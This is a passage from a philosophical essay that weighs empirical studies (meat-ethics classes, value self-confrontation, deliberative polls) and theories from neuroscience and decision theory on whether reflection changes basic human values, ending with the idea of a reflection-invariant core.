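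Campus receipts for 495 of the students showed that, among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the other. Two of the researchers, Singer and Cokelet, had expected the first group to buy less meat. Their colleague Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable difference, because he had found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors but report eating about as much of it.

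Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tested a similar class on 730 new students. This time all the students studied the argument against meat, and about half also watched an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms. The researchers compared the 113 students whose receipts they had with 226 students who were not on the courses.

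| Group | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Larger purchases containing meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, charity class | 29% (asked only afterwards) | 52% | 52% |
| First study, meat class | 43% (asked only afterwards) | 52% | 45% |
| Second study, no film | 37% before, 56% after | 50% | 47% |
| Second study, film | 35% before, 51% after | 51% | 37% |
| Second study, no class | not asked | 52% | 53% |

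The film made no detectable difference to the students' opinions. Those who saw it seem to have cut their meat purchases more than the other group, but there were so few receipts that the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it resembles Hume's point about the burning ships, because a vivid picture would have strengthened a concern without changing anyone's judgement.

Very few students became vegetarians. The researchers found one clear convert in the first study, where meat purchases fell overall because many students bought slightly less. Students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly. In the second study, students who said they would eat little or no factory-farmed meat for at least a month still bought meat in 17% of their purchases, compared with 26% for the others. The researchers also gave students in the first study a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and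 only 10% of those who used it chose a meal without meat, whichever class they had taken.

The effect in the first study showed no sign of fading over several weeks. The researchers had hoped to follow the second group for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it. The best evidence about longer periods comes from an experiment by Jalil and colleagues, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe. Economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and the health benefits of eating less of it. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

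Jalil's students learned facts that would matter to those who already cared about the climate or their health, while Rachels's readers were given a moral argument. Both groups cut back on meat by a few percentage points, so the size of the drop does not show whether anyone's basic values changed. Even Rachels's argument combines a factual claim, that farms cause great suffering, with an evaluative one, that the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to cause it. A student who came to accept either claim could start to agree that eating meat from these farms is unethical.

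Schwitzgebel and colleagues add that some students may have thought so all along and only then made a plan to act on it, while others may simply have found ham less appetising. Social pressure is another possibility. All the teaching assistants for the meat class in the first study were vegetarians, though in the second study students with meat-eating assistants cut back on meat about as much as the rest.

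Students in the charity class were less inclined than those in the meat class to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries, even though they had just read Singer's argument that such spending is wrong. The researchers suggest that the argument may have backfired. But they hadn't asked either group beforehand, so the meat class may instead have made its students slightly more willing to give things up in general. That would be some evidence of a change in values, and the researchers could easily have checked for it.

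### Measuring the facts and the caring separately

To tell whether people's values or their beliefs have changed, researchers would have to ask both what they believe the facts are and how much those facts matter to them. Suppose a student gives three figures before and after the class: how likely she thinks it is that an ordinary farm pig is in pain, how much she would pay to relieve a pig that is certainly in pain, and how much extra she would pay for pork from a pig that was certainly not in pain. If she is consistent, the third figure is the product of the first two.

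| | Chance that a farm pig is in pain | Would pay to relieve a pig certainly in pain | Would pay extra for pain-free pork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the class | 20% | £5 | £1 |
| After, if a belief changed | 60% | £5 | £3 |
| After, if a value changed | 20% | £15 | £3 |

Unlike her purchases alone, the middle figure would distinguish the two cases, because the question behind it stipulates the facts. But she might say £15 to seem kind, or because the class taught her that a pig's pain is more like a dog's than she had assumed. Having her spend real money would help with the first problem, and asking her how intensely pigs feel pain would help with the second. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked only whether eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, whether students planned to avoid it, and whether they should feel guilty about it, so their questionnaires cannot separate the two cases.

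### Confronting people with their own rankings

Psychologists came closer to this design about fifty years ago. Milton Rokeach thought people had thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, which shape the attitudes. In his method of value self-confrontation, students ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and family security, by their importance as guiding principles. He then showed them how earlier students had ranked the same values and pointed out that many put freedom far above equality. He told them this suggested that those students cared about their own freedom but not about other people's.

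In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen (1972) reports that students who had ranked equality low moved it up after this short procedure, and that the change lasted as long as 15 months. More of them also responded to invitations to join the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. Their opinions on matters such as housing integration changed too, but only after some weeks.

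Rokeach thinks people become dissatisfied with themselves when they notice the inconsistency, and move equality up the list to feel better. If so, the process starts from the desire to think well of oneself and leaves that desire unchanged. That would satisfy Sinhababu's principle that reasoning can change a desire only by starting from another one. Rokeach's explanation doesn't settle whether the students came to value equality for its own sake or as part of being a decent person. Their responses to the NAACP suggest that more than their words had changed, but are consistent with either possibility.

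Hollen's own experiment is the most useful for separating beliefs from values, because he measured both. About 320 students ranked the 18 values, said how far they supported various policies, and judged how much each policy would help or hinder "a world of beauty", one of the 18. A week later, about half of them read a short message from Rokeach, who was disappointed that students ranked beauty so low. Beauty rose from about 12th place to about 8th in this group and hardly moved in the other group. A month later, the 39 students Hollen retested still ranked it nearly four places higher than at the start.

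The students' support rose most for the policies they had said would do most for beauty, such as banning non-returnable bottles, and hardly at all for those they had thought irrelevant, such as legalising marijuana. Across the eight policies they expected to help, the order of the shifts matched the order of the ratings almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. We would expect this if beauty had become more important to them while their beliefs about how to achieve it stayed the same.

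But Hollen asked students what the policies would do for beauty before the message and not after it, so he could not check that those beliefs had stayed the same. The students also judged five statements that came with the message, including one that city surroundings already harmed people's physical and mental health. A student who had always cared about health could move beauty up the list because she now thought that health depended on it. Hollen counted such a move as a change of value, although it would come from a new belief about the means to health.

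Hollen describes an earlier experiment in which Milton Rosenberg measured people's values and beliefs before and after hypnotising them and telling them to reverse their feelings about a policy issue. They then brought the rest of their thinking into line, sometimes by changing how important they said a value was, but significantly more often by changing their beliefs about what the policy would do for their values. Hypnosis is very different from reflection, but the result suggests that when people have to resolve an inconsistency, they tend to revise their beliefs about means before they revise their ends.

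A later trial shows how a change in means can look like a change in ends. *Value self-confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* describes 87 overweight adults, some of whom went through Rokeach's procedure. The trial drew on a finding that people who succeed in losing weight tend to rank wisdom above happiness, while those who fail do not. Participants who went through the procedure lost more weight than the others over two months and kept it off for another year, apparently because they had come to rank wisdom higher relative to happiness. But they had joined to lose weight, and if they ranked wisdom higher because it seemed to help with that, they were valuing it as a means, at least at first.

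### Looking for reasons

Those experiments gave people information, if only about themselves and others. Timothy Wilson and his colleagues asked people only to think. In a 1991 study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less with those of expert tasters than the other students' ratings did. In a 1993 study, students chose a poster to take home. Those who first analysed their reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster rather than a print of a famous painting, and they were less happy with their choice when the researchers contacted them some weeks later.

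Wilson's explanation is that people do not have full access to the causes of their preferences, so they seize on reasons that are easy to put into words and adopt whatever preference those reasons support. Something similar happened to the people who argued for survey answers they had not given. The poster study is good evidence that thinking can change a preference without new facts. But the students' later regret suggests that analysing their old taste had only hidden it for a while. The study also tested a preference between posters, which is hardly a basic value.

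Gregory Maio and James Olson applied this idea to values in *Values as Truisms* (1998). They suggested that most people have never needed to build a case for values such as equality and helpfulness because everyone around them agrees, just as everyone agrees that people should brush their teeth. When Maio and Olson asked people to analyse their reasons for such values, people's ratings of the values changed. The ratings were more stable when they gave people supporting arguments first. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a systematic review of experiments designed to change values, lists this among several explanations of how such tasks work, some of which involve no conscious thought.

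Maio and Olson's experiment comes closest of these to showing that reflection alone affects something people would call a value, because the participants were told nothing new about the world. But someone who rates equality lower may care less about it, or may only be less sure how to defend it. Asking her to give up money for equality before and after reflecting would help distinguish the two.

### A weekend of discussion

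Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, give people much more time. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefings, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and answers the same questions again.

People's opinions often change a lot in deliberative polls, where participants spend a weekend learning about and discussing an issue. In the first such poll in Britain, in 1994, the share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. This was a change in belief about what works, and participants who wanted less crime before the weekend presumably still wanted it afterwards. In polls of electricity customers in Texas, far more participants became willing to pay extra for renewable energy. That change is harder to classify,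 because they may have come to care more about clean air or found out that renewable energy cost less than they had feared.

Fishkin and his colleagues have found in several polls that the participants who learned most also changed their opinions most, which suggests that information causes much of the change. This isn't proof, because people who pay close attention to the briefings may also listen more closely to each other. The effects can last. A year after more than 500 American voters took part in a 2019 poll, their voting differed from that of a comparison group. But their votes depended on what they believed about the parties as well as on what they wanted.

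In 2013, Christian List, Fishkin and others reported that after deliberation, participants' rankings of the options were easier to arrange along one scale, such as from cheap to green, even when participants still preferred different points on it. Discussion may therefore help people agree on what a choice is about without making them agree on what to choose. This is what one would expect of values from Taylor's word "oblique", but it would happen just as easily if participants' values stayed fixed and they only came to understand the question in the same way.

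### How much values drift anyway

To tell whether reflection changed people's answers, we need to know how much those answers vary without it. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people to judge the same acts three times, about a week apart. The acts came from dilemmas in which one person dies so that others can live, like the one on the footbridge. Many individual ratings changed between sessions although nobody had offered an argument, but fewer switched between approval and disapproval. Researchers who question people once before a class and once after it, with no comparison group, could easily mistake this variation for an effect of reflection. The receipts in the meat studies are therefore more trustworthy than the opinions in the second one, because the receipts had a comparison group, while every student who answered the questionnaire had taken the class.

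Over longer periods, personal values look fairly steady. Most surveys use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values, which includes security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. When researchers return to the same adults after some years, those who cared more than others about security usually still do, even if they have had children or moved abroad. Average scores change only slightly. This is evidence of stability in ordinary life, though, since most people don't spend those years examining their values. It is also weak evidence about changes that everyone shares, because a whole generation could come to care less about tradition while each person kept the same rank.

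In *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, Pop and David (2026) combined 35 studies and found that values were less stable. Deliberate interventions were associated with changes of about half a standard deviation in concern both for others and for one's own success. Education was associated with changes of about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the passage of time alone with changes of about 0.3 to 0.5. Concern for security and tradition changed most after wars and economic upheavals, which are not forms of reflection.

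These figures probably measure how far scores moved, not in which direction. Pop and David set out to find change in either direction, and they report positive figures for every group of values, although Schwartz's theory predicts that concern for others should tend to fall when concern for one's own success rises, and vice versa. If the figures ignore direction, random variation in people's answers would count as change, and it is less surprising that scores appear to change almost as much with time alone as after an intervention. The figures for interventions also come from only six samples in one case and three in the other. They are consistent with reflection changing values, but they add little to what the individual experiments show.

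*Value incoherence precedes value change (2025)* combined several long-term samples and found that people whose values initially fitted together in unusual ways, such as prizing both power and equality, changed their values more afterwards. These people may have noticed that their values conflicted and resolved the conflict. But people who fill in questionnaires carelessly will also give answers that fit together badly, and will answer differently the next time. To rule out carelessness, researchers would want to know whether the values that changed became more coherent, and whether people could explain why they had changed.

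### New values or old ones unfolding

What should count as a change of value is a philosophical question that the surveys cannot settle. Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable and distinguishes three ways they change. A person can replace a value, as when someone who gave animals no moral weight comes to give them some. They can add a value, such as compassion, while keeping all the others. Or they can refine a value, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

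Ammann argues that a change in values is genuine if it could have gone another way. This is her answer to the obvious objection that Clara's later view of honesty was latent in her earlier one. Clara might instead have decided that white lies are harmless, or that honesty counts only when it is voluntary. Ammann makes the same point about a child who hates all violence. The child could grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace.

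This is a sensible test for whether something was fixed in advance, but it does not separate values from beliefs, because beliefs may not be fixed in advance either. The pacifist and the defender of the state may both want as little violence as possible but disagree about how to achieve it. Clara is a better example because she could not learn from any fact about the world whether misleading someone with a true statement is as bad as lying.

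Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds in an open-ended world, so they keep meeting things they have never evaluated. Nobody is born with an attitude to spacesuits or contraceptives, and Ammann concludes that people can form an attitude to something truly new only by changing their values. People do keep meeting new things, but they can judge some of them by values they already have. Someone who hears of a new disease dislikes it at once because she already dislikes pain. To show that basic values change, one needs cases in which existing values leave the answer open, as Clara's seem to.

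Ammann also replies to those who say that only shallow values change. Suppose Garry comes to love poetry. They could say that he only ever wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it, but they could say the same whatever he came to love, so their theory can't be used to predict whether he will take to jazz. Explaining the student's change of diet by her lifelong wish to do what is right has the same fault. The objection is fair against pleasure in general, but weaker against deeper values that are specific enough to predict behaviour from, such as Roberta's supposed aversion to other people's suffering.

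Ammann also draws on Agnes Callard's idea of aspiration. A man signs up for a music class because he wants to love classical music, though he doesn't yet. He dimly sees something good in it and works to see it properly. A Humean can accept most of this, since the man starts with a desire to become someone who loves music. But if he succeeds, he will love the music for its own sake, much as someone who wanted something to live for might come to care about wild birds for their own sake.

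### Making values simpler

If reflection does change basic values, it might make them simpler and broader. Richard Ngo (2023) suggests in *Value systematization* that people who think about their values often come to see them as special cases of something more general. For example, somebody upset by oil spills, felled forests and dead rivers becomes an environmentalist. Ngo is mainly interested in whether AI systems will do the same, but his clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral feelings as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

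Ngo compares this to the way a physical theory absorbs earlier ones. But while a theory has to be simple and fit the data, people simplifying their values have to weigh simplicity against loyalty to the old ones. People weigh these differently, so two people could start from the same values and end up with different ones. No further fact would show which of them was right, so values that change in this way would be oblique in Taylor's sense.

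In one case he describes, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and begins to lie when it is useful. Honesty has changed from a terminal value into an instrumental one for her. Kubala's test here is whether she feels that she has lost anything if she can get the same good effects by lying.

A commenter on the essay saw no reason to make such a change. If a person cares about three things for their own sake, and a fourth sums them up, she can use the fourth as a guide and still care about the three. Ngo replied that the old values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, and that a thoughtful person will want an answer. That is a reason to settle the conflicts, but people also settle them one at a time by going with the stronger feeling. Another commenter compared the simple principle to a map of a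 person's values. The commenter argued that people who write down that they care only about welfare will feel bad if they follow that principle where it is wrong, because their values have not changed.

Taylor cites Peter Singer as an example of moral reflection changing a person. Singer is a good test case because he has published his views for more than fifty years. By his own account, he stopped eating meat after a lunch in Oxford in 1970, when a fellow student, Richard Keshen, turned down a dish containing meat and explained why. Singer also read Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines*, which describes factory farms. Because he met the argument and the facts at about the same time, his conversion is as hard to interpret as those of the students who later read Rachels.

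Peter Singer's moral theory has changed over his career. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argued that we should do what best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad. He also used to doubt that there were objective truths in ethics, but by 2014 he thought there were, partly because of the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. His practical conclusions have hardly changed. *Animal Liberation Now* (2023) makes much the same central argument about animals as the 1975 original, and he still says that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor.

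On paper, Singer changed a terminal value, something wanted for its own sake, from satisfying preferences to producing pleasure. The difference matters in the case of an imaginary machine that would give someone a lifetime of delightful experiences, none of them real. A woman who wants real friends would not get them from the machine, even if she never found out. Under Singer's earlier theory, this is a reason not to plug her in, but under his later theory it isn't. He and de Lazari-Radek argue that people's reluctance to use such a machine is a poor guide to what is good.

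But nobody has to choose whether to use the machine, and in the choices that Singer does face, the two theories nearly always agree. He may have cared about suffering all along and used each theory to try to describe that concern. In that case, he changed only his description of what he cares about. It is also possible that he now wants something different, and that his public commitments would have kept his advice the same either way. A real decision in which respecting someone's wishes would make everyone less happy, such as whether to keep a burdensome promise to a friend who has died, would distinguish these possibilities. If the later Singer broke such a promise without regret and the earlier one would have kept it, his theory would have changed what he cared about.

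## Whether inborn drives are the part that does not change

The inborn systems behind hunger, pain, pleasure and social feeling are the most concrete candidate for a core that reflection does not change. Singer's moral theory changed between 1979 and 2014, but touching a hot stove presumably hurt him just as much in both years, and he did not learn to dislike pain from an argument. If these systems stay the same whatever a person learns, claim 3 of clean separation, that some basic values survive any reflection, might be true even if everything else a person cares about can change.

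### A system that learns and a system that steers

The physicist Steven Byrnes, who now works on AI safety, has developed this idea in the most detail. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. It produces nothing useful at first and improves through experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and follows rules that come mostly from the genes. One such rule makes an underfed animal feel hungry, rewards it for getting food, and lowers its fertility.

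The Steering Subsystem also sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks the cortex learns in roughly similar ways in squirrels and people. They learn different things because, to simplify, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's brainstem rewards gaining status.

But the Steering Subsystem has no concept of status, debt or friendship. The genes can't refer to such concepts either, because nobody can know before birth which neurons in the cortex will represent them. Byrnes suggests that certain circuits learn to use a person's thoughts to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by a researcher who finds the theory promising, gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The learned circuits connect the thought of this mistake to an inborn reaction,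 and the person feels shame.

Some evidence supports the division. Byrnes cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where he would expect evolution to have put its detailed instructions. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant. But Byrnes calls the theory far from validated in its details and presents it as his own view, not a consensus.

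In Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem is a separate source of values, but the values people act on are not in it. Those values are mixed with what a person has learned, so the Steering Subsystem is not the value compartment that Taylor says the brain lacks. A goal such as getting out of debt comes from inborn drives and learned concepts together, and the striatum, which learns, produces the brain's running estimate of how good a plan is. The Steering Subsystem can override that estimate, as it may have done in the rats that suddenly wanted salt.

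### Where a hunger striker's values come from

Byrnes also argues that every motivation ultimately comes from an inborn drive. In *Big picture of motivation* (2026), he considers a woman on hunger strike for freedom. He thinks her desire to eat and her desire for freedom both come from drives, though she might say that the first comes from her body and the second from reason. We can ask her why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes, then ask the same about each answer until we reach something that simply feels good or bad to her. He thinks that feeling can only come from an inborn drive. He adds that if MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

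This is a good argument about what causes people to have values, but it doesn't show that the striker values freedom as a means of satisfying a drive. A woman may speak English because her parents moved to Leeds, but what she says need not be about Leeds. Similarly, the striker may value freedom for its own sake, even if inborn rewards first helped her to care about it. If so, two sisters with the same drives who grew up under different governments could have different terminal values, and their drives would not favour either set.

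Hedonists avoid this problem by claiming that people want only pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake. Pleasure would then be the core, and learning would change only people's beliefs about how to get it. The classic reply, from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, is that many pleasures depend on already wanting something other than pleasure. The striker will be delighted if the government frees its prisoners, but only because she wants them to be free.

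An imaginary machine that gives people a lifetime of delightful but unreal experiences raises the same problem. Some people say they would use it as long as they could forget having done so, while others find the idea horrifying. A hedonist has to say that the people who are horrified are wrong about what they want. They might be, but the only reason to think so is hedonism itself. Hedonism also doesn't easily explain why some people feel driven to take a drug they expect no pleasure from.

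### Whether drives stay fixed

The Asterisk essay calls the Steering Subsystem "relatively static". Its structures can rewire themselves to some extent throughout life, but much less than the cortex can. Individual drives can still change. Sexual desire arrives at puberty, illness can take away a person's appetite, and some weight-loss drugs reduce hunger. These changes have bodily causes, so they are not evidence that reflection changes drives directly, but reflection can lead someone to take such a drug. Byrnes accepts a more extreme case, in which a person considers surgery on her own Steering Subsystem and that system reacts favourably to the idea, so that her drives would help to change themselves.

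Even if the inborn rules never changed, the rewards they produce could. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine cells respond to how closely each note matches the song it learned from an older bird, but the same circuits suppress these error signals when it sings to a mate. The rule may be the same both times, but a wrong note has different effects. Byrnes holds that rewards in the brain also depend on what the animal is thinking. So the student who gave up meat might have the same drives as before she read the essay, yet feel sick at the smell of bacon because it now makes her think of a pig in a crate.

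Drives also differ between people. Byrnes says sociopaths can understand honour and justice well enough to answer quiz questions about them, but are not moved by them. He takes this as evidence that they lack some of the usual social drives. A core made of drives would therefore not be the same for everybody.

### Drives that people disown

A value is something a person is prepared to stand by. The hunger striker's hunger is inborn and no argument will remove it, but she doesn't stand by it, so it isn't one of her values. Similarly, a man might enjoy hurting people, but be appalled by that enjoyment and never act on it.

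In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes that a single brain circuit underlies both compassion and spite. He divides its effects into four kinds of reward, including "Sympathy Reward" and "Schadenfreude Reward". If he is right, enjoying an enemy's humiliation may be as natural as being glad about a friend's recovery from illness. Most people would be ashamed of the first feeling but endorse the second. If both are inborn, something else must determine which one a person values.

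Byrnes observes that the striker may give away all the food in her house to protect her strike, but she won't make careful plans to ensure that she gives in. He suggests that this is because making such plans requires her to think about herself, and people strongly associate thoughts of themselves with how they look to others. She is therefore more likely to make plans she would be proud of. On this view, people's endorsement of some desires over others also comes from a drive.

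This makes the wish for approval a better candidate for a core than hunger, because it would help determine a person's values. But even if this wish never changed, the values it encouraged would tend to vary with the person's surroundings. Someone who grows up among believers may be proud of her piety, while her cousin in the city may be proud of thinking for himself.

### Reward as evidence about values

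The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell also give inborn reward a central role, but they propose that it is evidence from which people learn what they value, rather than the thing they value. On this view, people have beliefs about their values, and a pleasant or unpleasant feeling changes those beliefs much as seeing wet pavement changes one's beliefs about the weather.

In their example, a person tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae, and she feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells her that they are healthy, which raises her estimate again, although she feels nothing in particular. She then reflects that she automatically recoils from putting insects in her mouth, which would explain her disgust whether or not eating larvae went against her values.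 So she discounts the disgust and partly restores her estimate, though she may still feel a little queasy.

The reasoning in the last step is ordinary probability. Suppose that, before feeling any disgust, she thinks there is a 50% chance that eating larvae goes against her values and, independently, a 40% chance that she has an automatic aversion to insects. Suppose also that either of these would certainly cause disgust and that nothing else would. The chance that she feels disgust is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Once she feels it, the chance that eating larvae goes against her values rises to

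$$\frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.71$$

If she then learns that she does have the automatic aversion, the chance falls back to 0.5, because she would have felt disgusted anyway. In the same way, someone who sees a wet pavement should be less confident that it rained after finding out that the sprinkler was on.

If Wentworth and Lorell are right, much of what looks like a change of values is a change in beliefs about values. The student may have learned from the essay, and from her reaction to it, that she had cared about pigs all along. The proposal also explains why people say things like "I thought I wanted that job". But people also say "I used to care about that", which suggests that their values themselves changed.

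The calculation assumes there is a fact, separate from her automatic aversion, about whether eating larvae goes against her values. Wentworth and Lorell concede that they have not shown this, and claim only that people reason as though they had real values to discover. They compare this to a computer programmed to believe it lives in a simple grid world but actually connected to a webcam. It would interpret every picture as evidence about objects on the grid, although there is no grid.

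Wentworth also compares values to a computer-drawn apple on a television screen. The apple exists nowhere else, but a viewer can still predict that a spot on its skin will be there in a minute. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer will conclude that the television is faulty, not that the apple has changed. A critic replied that if there is no apple behind the picture, the viewer decides what to call a fault. Suppose a man who loves singing finds it meaningless whenever he is ill. He could say that illness interferes with his feelings, or that he values singing only when he is well, and his feelings fit both descriptions.

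Wentworth answered that this sort of uncertainty is normal. In one statistical model of a gas, knowing the speed of every particle still leaves the temperature slightly uncertain, and temperature is still a useful concept. But when there are many particles, people who start from almost any reasonable assumptions will arrive at nearly the same temperature. There is no similar reason to expect people to agree about whether disgust at insects reveals a value or obscures one. When asked how to tell that an inborn reaction is not itself a value, Wentworth said he did not yet understand that part.

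The proposal describes well how people think about their values, but it assumes that there is a value to find. That value need not be permanent, since Wentworth allows that it might gradually change. Another critic said that people, like wine, become something new as they mature, rather than discovering what they always were. The proposal would be better supported if people with similar feelings reached the same beliefs about what they value after meeting the same facts and arguments in different orders.

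### When the thing valued is no longer there

Even a permanent value must be about something, and people's picture of the world can change so much that it no longer includes that thing. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* defines the term as what a person or machine goes through when its ontology, or picture of the world, changes, because goals that belonged to the old picture may make no sense in the new one. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which describes a hypothetical machine that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If someone replaces its picture of the world with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer determines which states it should prefer.

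De Blanc proposes a method of translation. Let $\phi(s' \mid s)$ be the degree to which a state $s$ in the new picture counts as the state $s'$ in the old one. The utility of the new state is then an average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find $\phi$, the method searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two pictures agree as closely as possible. It translates a state into the other picture, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and measures how far this differs from the direct prediction. It does the same for what the agent would see, then chooses the pair with the smallest total error.

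In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows, in rounded numbers, the best translation that de Blanc's program found in ten attempts. The last column shows the same translation applied to an agent that wants to stand on the third of the four squares instead.

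| New square | Counts as old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over as expected. The second is more difficult because the old third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the third square fits the first description and the fourth fits the second. The old utilities do not show which description mattered. The method favors the fourth square, which would be wrong for an agent that had cared about its distance from the left end.

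De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also points out that an agent avoids the crisis if its goal concerns only its own sensory signals, because a new theory doesn't change those signals. Inborn drives may be safe for the same reason, since a burned hand hurts no matter what its owner believes hands are made of. But the student's value doesn't have this protection, because she wants pigs not to suffer, and that concerns the pigs rather than her own sensations.

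### Survival without a soul

Wei Dai, who questioned Taylor about her essay, has applied de Blanc's idea to human beings. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house, until a prankster replaces its picture of the world with particle physics. The robot crashes because its goal was about coins and its new picture contains only particles. People who learn physics avoid this, according to Dai, because they keep their everyday picture of a world made up of themselves, other people and mere matter. They also keep their old values, and use physics only when they need it. Dai calls this clever but doubts that it would still work if, for example, there were many copies of the same person.

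LessWrong's example of a human crisis is a believer who loses faith in God. Dai thinks this is a mild case at most, because the new picture of the world is the old one without God. A commenter replied that the difference is enormous for someone who derived every duty from God's wishes, since she now has no duties.

Giving up belief in the soul is a harder case. Suppose Ruth has always believed that she is a soul and wanted to go on existing, and then becomes convinced that there are no souls. If a car swerves towards her, she will be as frightened as ever, because that reaction never depended on her beliefs about souls. But suppose she develops dementia, and there were a treatment that would preserve her memory and character but shorten her life by five years. When she believed in her soul, she would have thought that dementia did not threaten her existence, so her wish to go on existing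 would have given her a reason to refuse. Now she might decide that she exists for as long as her body lives, and refuse, or that she exists only while her memories and character do, and accept. Her old wish gives her no reason to prefer either answer.

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky approaches such cases by imagining someone who values warmth in the world for its own sake and then learns that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. She might despair, thinking there is no such thing as heat. Yudkowsky replies that this reaction contains a value judgement, that only something basic to physics can matter. He recommends that when a thing turns out to be made of other things, people by default feel about those things as they felt about the original.

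Yudkowsky describes three ways to respond when a person loses a false belief on which they had built a theory, such as the theory that an act is good if God wants it. Ruth's options would be to conclude that nobody ever really survives and stop caring about survival, to look for whatever most resembles a soul, or to return to the plain wish to go on living that she had before anyone told her about souls. He finds the last response the most appealing in cases like this. It would save Ruth from despair, but she still would not know whether to have the treatment, because her original wish did not distinguish between her body and her memories either.

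He also suggests asking what we would have thought if we had always known the truth. That may work for heat, but it works less well for survival, because philosophers who reject souls still disagree about whether a person could survive the loss of all her memories.

### Choosing a translation

Yudkowsky admits that consistency can't settle these questions. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth and someone who now values the motion of particles are both consistent, and neither has a reason to become like the other. He offers his approach as advice to people who are still undecided. He also notes that people may have to split a single value. If they had valued both the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers as "warmth", they would have to decide whether to keep caring about both.

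Taylor therefore disagrees with him less than it seems, since both regard the choice of translation as a value judgement. She draws a more pessimistic conclusion because, as she told Dai, she expects every translation to distort something. She compares a change of theory to learning that a house has more rooms than one thought, connected differently, so that the old plan can't be matched exactly to the new one.

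The value judgement in de Blanc's method is how to weight the errors. The method gives equal weight to errors about moving left, moving right and what the agent sees. An agent that cared more about one kind of error could weight them differently and might get a different translation.

But a distortion does not always matter. Relativity changed what physicists mean by time, yet the difference is too small to affect anyone's wish to meet a friend's train. In the corridor, any sensible measure would match the old right end with the new one. Taylor's argument is strong only for values whose object was one thing in the old picture and becomes two or more in the new one. Survival is such a value, and moral responsibility may be another for people who thought their choices had no earlier causes.

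For values like these, learning a new fact can leave a person without a definite value until she forms one. A defender of claim 2, that learning does not change basic values, could say that Ruth's wish to survive was always vague and has not changed. But then the wish was never definite enough to guide her decision about the treatment, and whatever guides her now is partly new.

Dai hopes for a general method of translation but takes seriously the possibility that no method would be principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary choices. Even a good method might not settle the matter for Ruth. If it implied that she would survive the loss of her memories, she could still consider what dementia would do to her and decide that she did not want that kind of survival.

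## What might survive full information and long reflection

Ruth, who has stopped believing in souls, might make a decision about her treatment and then change it after another year's thought. With all the relevant facts and unlimited time, she would probably change her mind about many other things too. But she might keep some of her values however her thinking went. If so, claim 3 of clean separation, that some basic values survive any reflection, would be true of her.

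### A test for the core

A value belongs to Ruth's reflection-invariant core if she holds it now and still holds it at the end of every acceptable course of reflection. Let $V_0$ be the basic values she holds now and $R$ the set of acceptable courses. Since her thinking may never come to an end, let $V(r)$ be the values that she holds permanently from some point in course $r$ onwards. Then

$$\text{core} = V_0 \cap \bigcap_{r \in R} V(r)$$

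Suppose only two ways for Ruth to reflect are acceptable. She could spend decades reading philosophy, or spend them travelling and talking to people.

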